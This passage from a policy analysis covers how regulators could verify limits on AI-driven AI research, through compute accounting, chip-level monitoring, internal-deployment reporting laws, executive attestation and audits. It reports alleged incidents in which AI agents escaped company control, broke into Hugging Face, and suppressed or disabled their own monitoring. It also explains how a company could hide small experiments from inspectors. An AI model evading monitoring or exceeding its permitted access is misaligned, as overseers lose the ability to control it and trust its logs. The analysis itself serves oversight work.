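Scher and Thiergart regard finding a place for the inspector to repeat the work as a major obstacle, because rival states would need a data center that both trusted not to leak the code and models. A domestic regulator has an easier task, because it could require the company to set aside some of its own machines and let inspectors supervise them.

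### What inspectors could use now

Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart surveyed in November 2024 needed years of research. But they assumed the violator would be a well-resourced state, and some of the methods would be easier to use on a company legally required to cooperate.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips exist and stay where they are | Possible immediately, given access to the sites |
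| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Separate groups can't efficiently share a large training run | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Workload classification | Which chips are training a model | Accurate in tests in 2026, but needs protected readings or outside probes |
| Re-running jobs | Declared jobs are genuine | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs new chips or an added processor, and better protection against tampering |
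| A secure processor beside each chip | The chip's memory matches the declared job | Still at an early design stage in April 2026 |

Limits on data links are the least familiar of these. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If the group generates a million tokens a second at four bytes each, a link of four megabytes a second is enough to send them out. To train a model together, groups must exchange changes to its weights. A full set of changes for a model with a trillion parameters could be a terabyte, which would take almost three days to send over the same link. Better methods for training across scattered sites could reduce the amount of data, which is one reason the MIRI draft treaty would restrict research on them. The limit would also do little to stop internal agents, which need only send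 text.

The secure processor has taken longer than Scher and Thiergart hoped. They thought developers could design and test one version, known as FlexHEG, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Seventeen months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the broader FlexHEG framework as still in early design. Workload classification has gone better than they expected. They thought identifying jobs from power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) extends the work on power measurements to workloads that an operator has declared.

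No single method has to be perfect if a company must defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues (2025), in a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the verification of AI agreements into six layers. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier belongs to the layer of monitoring built into chips. A company that fooled the classifier would still have to explain its power use, its schedules and the jobs that inspectors chose to repeat.

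### What a small accounting error can hide

An error of 2% would be respectable in an account this complicated, but for a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents it amounts to 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours a month. The table compares this with several kinds of work, again assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Work | FLOP | Chip-hours | Share of the company's month |
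|---|---|---|---|
| Training run at the former US reporting threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 19% |
| Training run ten times the draft treaty's upper limit | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 1.9% |
| Training run at the draft treaty's upper limit | 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 0.19% |
| A project at the scale Barnett studied | 10²¹ | 690 | 0.0002% |

An account of a developer's compute use with a 2% error could rule out a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which developers had to report to the US government until January 2025. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could still go undetected because it would need less than a tenth of the computing time left unaccounted for.

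A compute account doesn't help detect small experiments. Around half of the innovations in Peter Barnett's July 2025 study needed less than 8 H100-equivalents, so the 10,000 missing chips could supply 1,250 such projects at once. Random re-running wouldn't find one such project either, because the inspector would need about 1.5 million picks for a 95% chance of hitting it. For projects this small, agent logs, code histories and people who know about the work are better sources than a compute account.

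Some advances are harder to develop on so few chips. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at small and large scales. For example, Chan and colleagues report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Someone who tested the transformer only at the smaller scale would have badly underestimated its advantage at the larger one.

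This helps inspectors less than it might seem to. A single H100 can perform 3 × 10¹⁶ operations in little more than a minute, so a hidden team could have seen the transformer's advantage growing with only a few chips. The team would need much larger tests to learn whether such a trend continues in a frontier model, but even a test of 10²³ FLOP would take only about 69,000 chip-hours. That is 0.02% of the hypothetical company's compute for the month, well within the 2% error.

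Larger tests are easier to find for other reasons. Finishing a 10²³ FLOP test in a week would take more than 400 chips working together. The test would appear in the job schedule, produce a series of saved models and probably have several people monitoring it. If the method is later used in a flagship model's training run, an inspector can ask for the earlier tests and look them up in the compute account. If they are not there, the company must have tested the method on undeclared chips, labelled the tests as something else, or got the method from outside.

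## Requiring developers to report internal use

An inspector can check a compute account or an agent log only if the company produces one. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require some developers to tell a public authority about models they use internally. These laws mainly require developers to report how dangerous the models are, and none requires them to report how much of their research is done by AI systems.

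### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its rules on internal use apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. SB 53 requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months unless they notify the office of another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

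Each company must also publish a framework explaining how it manages such risks. The framework must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The public does not see the summaries. Amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to a California Assembly analysis.

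New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments define large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* gives the threshold as $500 million a year. Companies will send their summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as having broad powers to make and enforce rules. The final act omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute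 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose such a risk. Companies may sign a Code of Practice that explains how to comply.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
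| Who reports | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers the duty | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | Placing a model on the market |
| What they report | A summary of the assessment | The same | A safety framework and a detailed Model Report |
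| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months | At release, then after material changes |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

A company that used its models only internally and was funded by investors might have almost no revenue. The revenue test would then exempt it from both states' summary requirements, however advanced its models were.

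### Internal models that the definitions miss

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace such gaps to product law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it. Their clearest example is a bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would prohibit companies from deploying a model that does not comply, but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a model internally for years without triggering the prohibition. The bill would also let officials demand code, training data and model weights from developers, but officials would first need to know which companies to ask.

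California and New York also define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Their laws partly cover internal use by requiring companies to review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". If ten researchers spend a month using a new model to rewrite training code, the company can call this a trial rather than extensive use. New York's department could use its rulemaking powers to set a threshold, such as a number of users or an amount of compute.

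New York does more than California to identify the developers it regulates. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. This gives the department a list of companies, but not of the models each one uses internally.

Internal models also keep changing after a company assesses them. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system's abilities may be substantially different, but the company decides what counts as a substantial change and can treat every step as minor. The EU's Code has a similar weakness. It requires an updated Model Report when capabilities change materially, for instance because the model has more tools, but the provider decides whether a change is material.

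Whether the EU rules cover internal models is also disputed. Article 2 of the Act applies to providers "placing on the market" a general-purpose model, and a company that uses a model only for its own research has not obviously done that. This matters because the Code calls for Model Reports only for models placed on the market. For an internal model, the AI Office would mostly have to rely on the company's framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

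Kwon and Casper offer a reading of the Act that would cover internal models. The Act also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which Article 3 defines to include supply for the company's "own use". Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Developers can hardly use a model for research without connecting it to tools, code and computers, which makes it part of a system. On this reading, an internal coding agent would bring its underlying model within the Act. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research wouldn't apply, because speeding up commercial model development is product work.

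No court has tested this reading. Recital 97 also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which supports Kwon and Casper. But it excludes models used before market release solely for research, development and prototyping, and a company could argue that an internal research model falls under this exclusion. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create duties. The argument is also strongest for systems that a company uses inside the EU, while most frontier developers are based in the United States.

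### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment published a year after SB 53 passed, describes the law as a way to generate evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The review calls SB 53 a critical first step but treats some basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems, get enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

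The first year offers less evidence about the internal-use summaries, because they are confidential. Outsiders can't tell how candid developers are in them or whether the emergency office has acted on any of them. The office may also have trouble judging candour. Kwon and Casper found that SB 53 requires summaries rather than the underlying test data and gives the state no independent way to verify them. An accurate summary can also leave out what matters most, as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report did.

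Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI was slow to disclose its loss of control over models. If that is right, mandatory incident reporting did not ensure prompt disclosure even for a serious incident.

### What a useful report would contain

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to specify what the laws leave vague. They cover every model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining key infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. They sort the disclosures into four categories, and the last column of the table shows how useful each would be to an inspector enforcing a ban, cap or waiting period.

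| Category | Examples of what the company would disclose | Value to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skills, and their share of internal inference | Shows whether the company has a model that could do the prohibited work |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | Comes closest to showing how much research the company has handed over |
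| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, interaction logs, and attempts to defeat the safeguards | Shows which logs the inspector can ask for |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and planned responses to worrying behavior | Gives the inspector the company's own rules to check against its logs |

Because companies may not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues prioritize four disclosures that they consider valuable and not very burdensome. Three concern safety: which worrying behaviors the company monitors and how it would respond, how much the abilities of internal and public models differ, and what safeguards are in place. The fourth is the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, along with the review methods. This is the only one of the four that measures human involvement in building the next model. If a company reports 30%, the regulator knows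 that the other 70% of changes had no expert review, but not whether people or agents wrote them.

Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active at once and how long each has been running, but judged both less important. That makes sense for assessing risk. But to enforce the waiting period in Becker's bill, the state would also need developers to report the date each model was first used.

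Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. One definition of a significant change, which they take from Delaney and colleagues, is anything that invalidates the company's published safety case, its structured argument that the model is safe. A company would also have to report any new privileged use, even if it thought the overall risk was the same. Charnock and colleagues concede that companies could be tempted to rush their reports or file them improperly if they had to report often.

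If developers report only on a fixed schedule, a model's whole period of purely internal use could fall between reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a company began using a model the day after a quarterly filing and announced it six weeks later, the next filing would arrive about seven weeks after the announcement.

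The guide would help companies write a single report that satisfies California, New York and the EU's Code. A company would write this report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. The report would cover threats from company insiders, though Maheshwari and colleagues intend those details mainly for regulators. They would generally let companies focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model. This keeps the work manageable, but a regulator enforcing a ban on AI-driven AI development would also need to know about older models, which can still design experiments and write training code.

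### Reporting automation as well as risk

If a company's agents went from doing 30% of its research to doing 80% in one quarter, and its safety team concluded that the risk of catastrophe was still low, the company could truthfully send California the same summary as in the previous quarter. The EU's Code addresses AI-driven development more directly, because a Model Report must describe how the provider has used the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". But a company could satisfy this requirement with a paragraph that contained no figures.

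*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the Washington policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that covered developers report the automation of their AI research to the federal government. Each would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. This borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly accounts and promptly announce major events in between. If a developer found on Friday, October 2 that its agents had begun launching training runs on their own, and this counted as material, it would have to tell the government by Thursday, October 8. With quarterly filings alone, the report would not be due until after the end of December.

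The blueprint would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the test is based on spending instead of revenue, it would include a company that sells nothing.

The quarterly reports would rest on figures that an examiner can audit, above all the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four broad categories of activity. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the agents had done, would only supplement these. Companies would also report how much of the agents' output people had examined. To count as meaningful, human oversight would have to meet conditions such as these:

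- People can and do intervene before the company integrates an AI system's work into its wider research.
- The volume and speed of the work still allow a supervisor to assess each distinct action.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.

These figures would be far more useful to California than a risk summary. The state could compare the reported compute share with scheduler records and agent logs, and the review rate with records of approvals. But "autonomous work" is as open to interpretation as "recursive self-improvement", and a company could lower its figure by leaving out the experiments that agents design and launch. The blueprint leaves measurement rules to the regulator, who would also need to define a material change so that companies couldn't dismiss each small step as immaterial.

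In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the group's framework for disclosing how companies use AI to develop new models would give Washington a closer look at this work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, also recommends that Congress require companies by law to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated AI research.

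### Voluntary commitments and access for rivals

For now, the federal government relies on promises from developers. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a set of commitments, known as the White House Accord, with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", including controls to monitor what models can do. The audits could eventually give outsiders a view of internal use. But the commitments are only morally binding, so they give the government no legal basis for punishing a company that leaves something out.

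An earlier voluntary federal testing framework may go further on internal use. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that it seemed to limit how a company's staff could use a new model while the government evaluated it. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Employees and outside researchers who don't know the rule can't recognise when a company breaks it.

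Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September, before the Accord, to ask for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. They welcomed companies' voluntary transparency as progress but complained that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Developers could also share their internal models with rival developers. Competitors have the skills to test a model thoroughly and a commercial reason to report anything suspicious, and they would learn of a powerful model long before its release. But access to the model would not reveal what its owner used it for. It could also defeat the purpose of a ban or cap, because rivals could use the model to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues worry that disclosing a large shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to accelerate,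 and access to the model would push them harder. A government testing body could examine the same model and would have no competing product to build.

### Whether a lawbreaker would report itself

The obvious objection is that a company breaking the law will not say so in its quarterly report. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because published frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use later. They were writing about laws that require disclosure and prohibit very little. Under a ban or cap, an honest report could be an admission of a violation, so companies would have a much stronger incentive to mislead.

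The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint tries to encourage honest reporting by protecting developers from penalties for a truthful disclosure alone. It would punish knowingly false statements and failures to keep the required records. That works for a law meant to inform the government. If California combined it with a compute cap, the state would have to decide whether a company that truthfully reported exceeding the cap could still be punished for exceeding it. Allowing punishment would again give companies over the cap a reason to lie, while ruling it out would leave the cap with little force.

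A duty to report helps the inspector because it creates a second offence that is easier to prove. The inspector may only need to show that a company left an internal model out of its report, which would be lawful without the duty, rather than that the model did prohibited research. For example, if a company lists three models that its researchers use and a fourth appears in an agent log, the list is wrong whatever the fourth model was doing.

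Reports would also expose companies that break a rule without trying to hide it. Whether compute counts towards a cap is often open to interpretation, and a company that sincerely classifies its agents' experiments as ordinary research has no reason to conceal them. A regulator who saw the figures could reject the classification. Honest reports from other companies would also give the regulator a basis for comparison. If four similar companies each reported that agents used about 20% of their compute and a fifth reported 3%, the regulator would have reason to investigate the fifth first.

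The current laws would support few cases of this kind. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) notes that SB 53 holds developers accountable to their own commitments. A company that makes few commitments therefore has few it can violate. The law also excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and its maximum civil penalty is $1 million, which one OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use would spend on agents in about 143 days.

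The larger difficulty is that a summary of risk is mostly a judgement, which a regulator can rarely prove false. A reporting law meant to support a ban would need to require developers to report specific facts: every model that staff or agents have used for AI research, when each was first used, how much compute it consumed, and which training runs used the results.

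## Making executives vouch for reports and punishing false statements

Even a report of specific facts needs someone to answer for it. Many people work on a large company's filing, and if a figure turns out to be false, each can say they relied on someone else's numbers. An attestation settles in advance who is responsible, because a named person signs a statement that a report is true or that the company has kept a rule.

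The law has to specify who signs, what they certify, what they must check first and what happens if the statement is false. For a compute report, the chief executive might certify how many chip-hours the company's agents used, after staff have compared the scheduler's records with the agent logs. If the number is wrong, the signature establishes who vouched for it, but a prosecutor still has to prove what the chief executive knew.

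### The Sarbanes-Oxley model

Scher suggests using the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a model for attestations about AI research. Congress passed the Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Sections 302 and 906 require a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to vouch personally for the reports it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Under section 302, both officers certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement or misleading omission of a material fact and presents the company's finances fairly. They also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to bring them accurate information. They must have evaluated these controls recently, and must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people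 who help run the controls.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, as published by vLex, requires both officers to certify in writing that a report containing financial statements fully complies with securities reporting law. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

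Both offences require knowledge, so the difference between them is small. In criminal law, "willfully" usually means that a person also knew the conduct was unlawful. An executive who signs a report they know contains a false revenue figure has acted knowingly. If the same executive had emailed a lawyer to ask about the prison term for signing, that email would help to prove wilfulness.

Section 302 covers the whole report, so the chief executive of a listed AI developer already vouches for anything material in it about automated research. But neither section requires a company to report how much of its research is automated.

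### How certification has worked

HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five former chief financial officers pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had committed the fraud and hidden it from him, and in June 2005 a jury in Alabama acquitted him on all 36 counts. He had signed the accounts, but the jury was not convinced that he knew they were false. Four years later, a judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion in a shareholders' civil suit, which required less proof.

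The SEC alleged that senior HealthSouth officers raised the fraud with Scrushy in mid-2002 because they were worried about having to certify the accounts. Weston Smith, the finance chief at the time, signed anyway and later pleaded guilty to false certification. The fraud lasted until early 2003.

Studies of other companies differ on whether certification gave investors new information. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined a 2002 SEC order that made the heads of more than 900 large companies swear to their accounts, and found no significant market reaction. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) examined the 42 bank holding companies under the same order and found that their share prices rose when executives certified. Hirtle's explanation was that outsiders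 find banks especially hard to assess, which is also true of AI developers. But higher share prices show only that investors felt reassured, and don't establish that the accounts were accurate.

Research on the accounts themselves is more useful here. In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that companies became more cautious, recognising losses faster than gains. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that manipulation through accounting estimates fell after the Act, while manipulation through real business decisions rose. A manager who would once have adjusted an estimate might instead cut research spending to reach the same profit, and could then certify the result truthfully. The Act also brought in stricter audits and a new audit regulator, so neither study can isolate the effect of the signatures.

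AI developers could respond in the same way. If executives had to certify only the compute their company's own agents used, the company might buy more research help from a rival and truthfully certify a lower figure.

### Existing penalties for false statements

No current AI law copies the Sarbanes-Oxley signature, but several laws punish false statements that an AI developer might make.

| Law | False statements it covers | Who is liable | Maximum penalty |
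|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework | Company | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | False statements in required reporting | Company | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the European Commission's requests for information | Company | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
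| US false-statements law | Knowingly and wilfully false material statements to federal authorities | Company or individual | Five years in prison, plus fines |
| US securities fraud law | Materially false statements to investors | Company or individual | 20 years in prison, plus fines |

SB 53 covers false statements on only a narrow set of subjects. If a company said that agents did 10% of its research when they did 60%, California would have to show that the figure concerned catastrophic risk or a commitment in the company's framework. The EU rule covers answers on any subject the Commission may properly ask about, and the Commission can fine a company for an incorrect answer whether the error was negligent or deliberate.

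The federal false-statements law applies even to voluntary reports, so an executive who knowingly lied to a federal agency about complying with the White House Accord could be committing a crime.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors used securities law to charge Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors about its automation rate. According to the indictment, he claimed that AI completed more than 90% of purchases automatically, when the true rate was effectively zero and overseas workers made them by hand. An AI developer under a ban might still exaggerate its automation to investors while understating it to the regulator, so an inspector should compare what the company tells each of them.

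### Complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The February 2026 accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, and that the company appeared not to have applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

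The second accusation, in September, was simpler to check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to rate each new model on a scale of one to three in each of four risk categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings in the documentation for three later releases. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and that it still managed the most serious risks through an older framework. The Midas Project says the older framework has no category for loss of control.

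No penalty under SB 53 has become public in either case. If each of the three releases counted as a violation, the maximum would be $3 million. The complaints show how much the wording of a promise matters. Anyone can check whether a document contains a rating from one to three, but the argument about "ambiguous" safeguards depended on OpenAI's own judgement of what its model could do.

Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit of November 16 relies on older laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. Bonta may have chosen these laws because, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 did not cover the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company,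 Hugging Face.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times, yet refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and published detailed reports (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The case is at an early stage.

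California sued two OpenAI entities but no named executive. Florida had already sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT in June. Its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida will have to connect Altman to the statements it considers deceptive, a connection that would already exist if he had signed them under a certification law.

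### An attestation that can be proved false

The example below contrasts vague statements with ones that an inspector could disprove. The chief executive of the imaginary company with 500,000 H100-equivalents signs statements covering the 90 days to June 30, 2027. The company had 1,080 million chip-hours available in that period.

| Subject | Vague statement | Falsifiable statement | What would disprove it |
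|---|---|---|---|
| Models | "We use AI responsibly in our research." | "Annex A lists every model that our staff or agents used for AI research, with the date of first use. They used no others." | An agent log that names an unlisted model or shows earlier use |
| Compute | "Internal AI use took a modest share of our compute." | "Internal agents used 97 million chip-hours, 9% of the 1,080 million we owned or rented. Annex B lists all model access we bought from others." | Job records, invoices or agent logs that give a different total |
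| Human control | "People exercise appropriate oversight of experiments." | "A named employee approved each experiment in writing before an agent launched it, except the 14 in Annex C." | One unlisted launch without an earlier approval |
| Logs | "We maintain robust monitoring." | "We logged every agent session. Annex D lists all interruptions." | Agent activity in network or job records with no matching log |
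| Checks before signing | "I made reasonable inquiries." | "On July 12 I reviewed a comparison of 500 randomly chosen jobs with our agent logs. Annex E gives all nine mismatches." | Records showing that nobody made the comparison, or that it found more mismatches |

The statements in the vague column could be true of almost any company. To prove that oversight was not "appropriate", people would first have to agree on what appropriate oversight is.

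The falsifiable version also leaves out the phrase "to the best of my knowledge". With that phrase, the chief executive's statement could still be true even if an inspector found an unlisted model. The knowledge requirement belongs in the criminal penalty instead. The company would then have to correct any false figure and might pay a civil fine, but the executive would go to prison only if they knew the figure was false when they signed.

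Honest signers will sometimes be wrong. OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's lawsuit. A chief executive could sign the statement about logs in good faith while agents were switching the logs off. The law should therefore give signers a short deadline to correct a statement once they learn of an error, and penalize them if they stay silent.

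### Signatures from several divisions

Scher proposes a version for declared developers in which at least five employees from different divisions periodically attest that no restricted research is active or planned. These attestations are cheap, and Scher ranks them sixth among twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Training researchers in the rules would strengthen the attestations, because employees can't truthfully rule out restricted research if they don't know what is restricted.

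Requiring more signatures adds people who might refuse. Suppose a company is breaking the rule, all five signers know about it, and each has a 20% chance of refusing to sign. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). But if the company confines the project to one signer's division, the other four can sign honestly without knowing about it, and the chance falls to 20%. It could fall further if managers choose signers for their loyalty.

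A regulator could make certification more effective by choosing the signers itself and asking each about facts they are in a position to know. The head of computing would sign for chip-hours, the head of finance for outside purchases, and the engineers who run the agent platform for the list of models. The company would then need false statements from specific people to hide an unlisted model, and any of them might later become a witness.

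### Ignorance, small fines and determined violators

Scrushy's acquittal shows the main weakness of criminal certification. A chief executive can sign a false report and plausibly claim not to have known it was false. Some may avoid finding out. American courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, but prosecutors must prove both the belief and the steps. An executive who never asks how many experiments agents launch may escape conviction.

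Having executives certify the checks themselves narrows this gap. If the chief executive signs that they reviewed a comparison of 500 jobs, a prosecutor can try to prove that they never saw it, which is easier than proving what they believed about thousands of experiments. When misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley also lets the SEC recover bonuses and stock profits from the chief executive and finance chief, even if someone else was to blame and they knew nothing about it. In 2011 the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto returned $2.8 million under this section, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. An AI law could likewise require executives to return a year's bonus if a compute figure they certified proved badly wrong.

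Fines on companies need to be much larger to matter. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to pay SB 53's maximum fine in less than 11 minutes. The EU's 3% fine would cost it $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. Personal fines can be just as weak if the company can reimburse them, but a chief executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to the company.

Attestations and penalties would not stop leaders who had already decided to break a ban and hide it. Scher expects attestations to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, and at HealthSouth people who knew about the fraud signed anyway. A false signature would at least give prosecutors another charge if inspectors or insiders later exposed the project. Attestations probably do more at companies whose leaders would rather comply but have not checked closely whether they are complying. A chief executive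 who faces prison for knowingly signing a false 9% figure has a good reason to ask how staff calculated it.

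## Auditing internal use on site

In an audit, outsiders do the checking, whereas executives who certify a report usually rely on their own staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' claims and judge their practices against set standards, using deep but secure access to non-public information. The proposal concerns safety and security, not a ban on AI-driven AI development, but it covers much of what an enforcer of such a ban would need to see, including internal models, compute and decision-making. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the field they describe.

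### An audit from start to finish

Suppose Becker's waiting period has become law and an auditor must check whether a developer complied with it for one quarter. The auditor first sets the scope, which covers the rule, the dates, and the models and machines to examine. If the scope is too narrow, the audit can miss a breach even if its findings are correct. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine the best-known system and overlook a riskier one. The scope should include every model that an employee or agent can reach, and the auditor should be free to widen it.

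The auditor then needs access to the records, preferably through a read-only account on the company's own systems. An auditor who searches the log database directly may find sessions that the company would not have chosen to send. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences, as existing auditing standards allow. For example, if the company withholds the launch records for one cluster of chips, the auditor should not report that the cluster complied.

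The table lists the main records for an audit of internal use.

| Record | What the auditor wants to know | A result that the company would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | Which model did the work, who asked for it and what it changed | An agent rewrote the next model's training code after a request that gave only a broad goal |
| Permission lists | What agents could do without a person's approval, and when this changed | The written list bars agents from starting training runs, but the live settings allow it |
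| Launch approvals | Who approved each experiment, when, and what they had read | The approval is dated after the launch |
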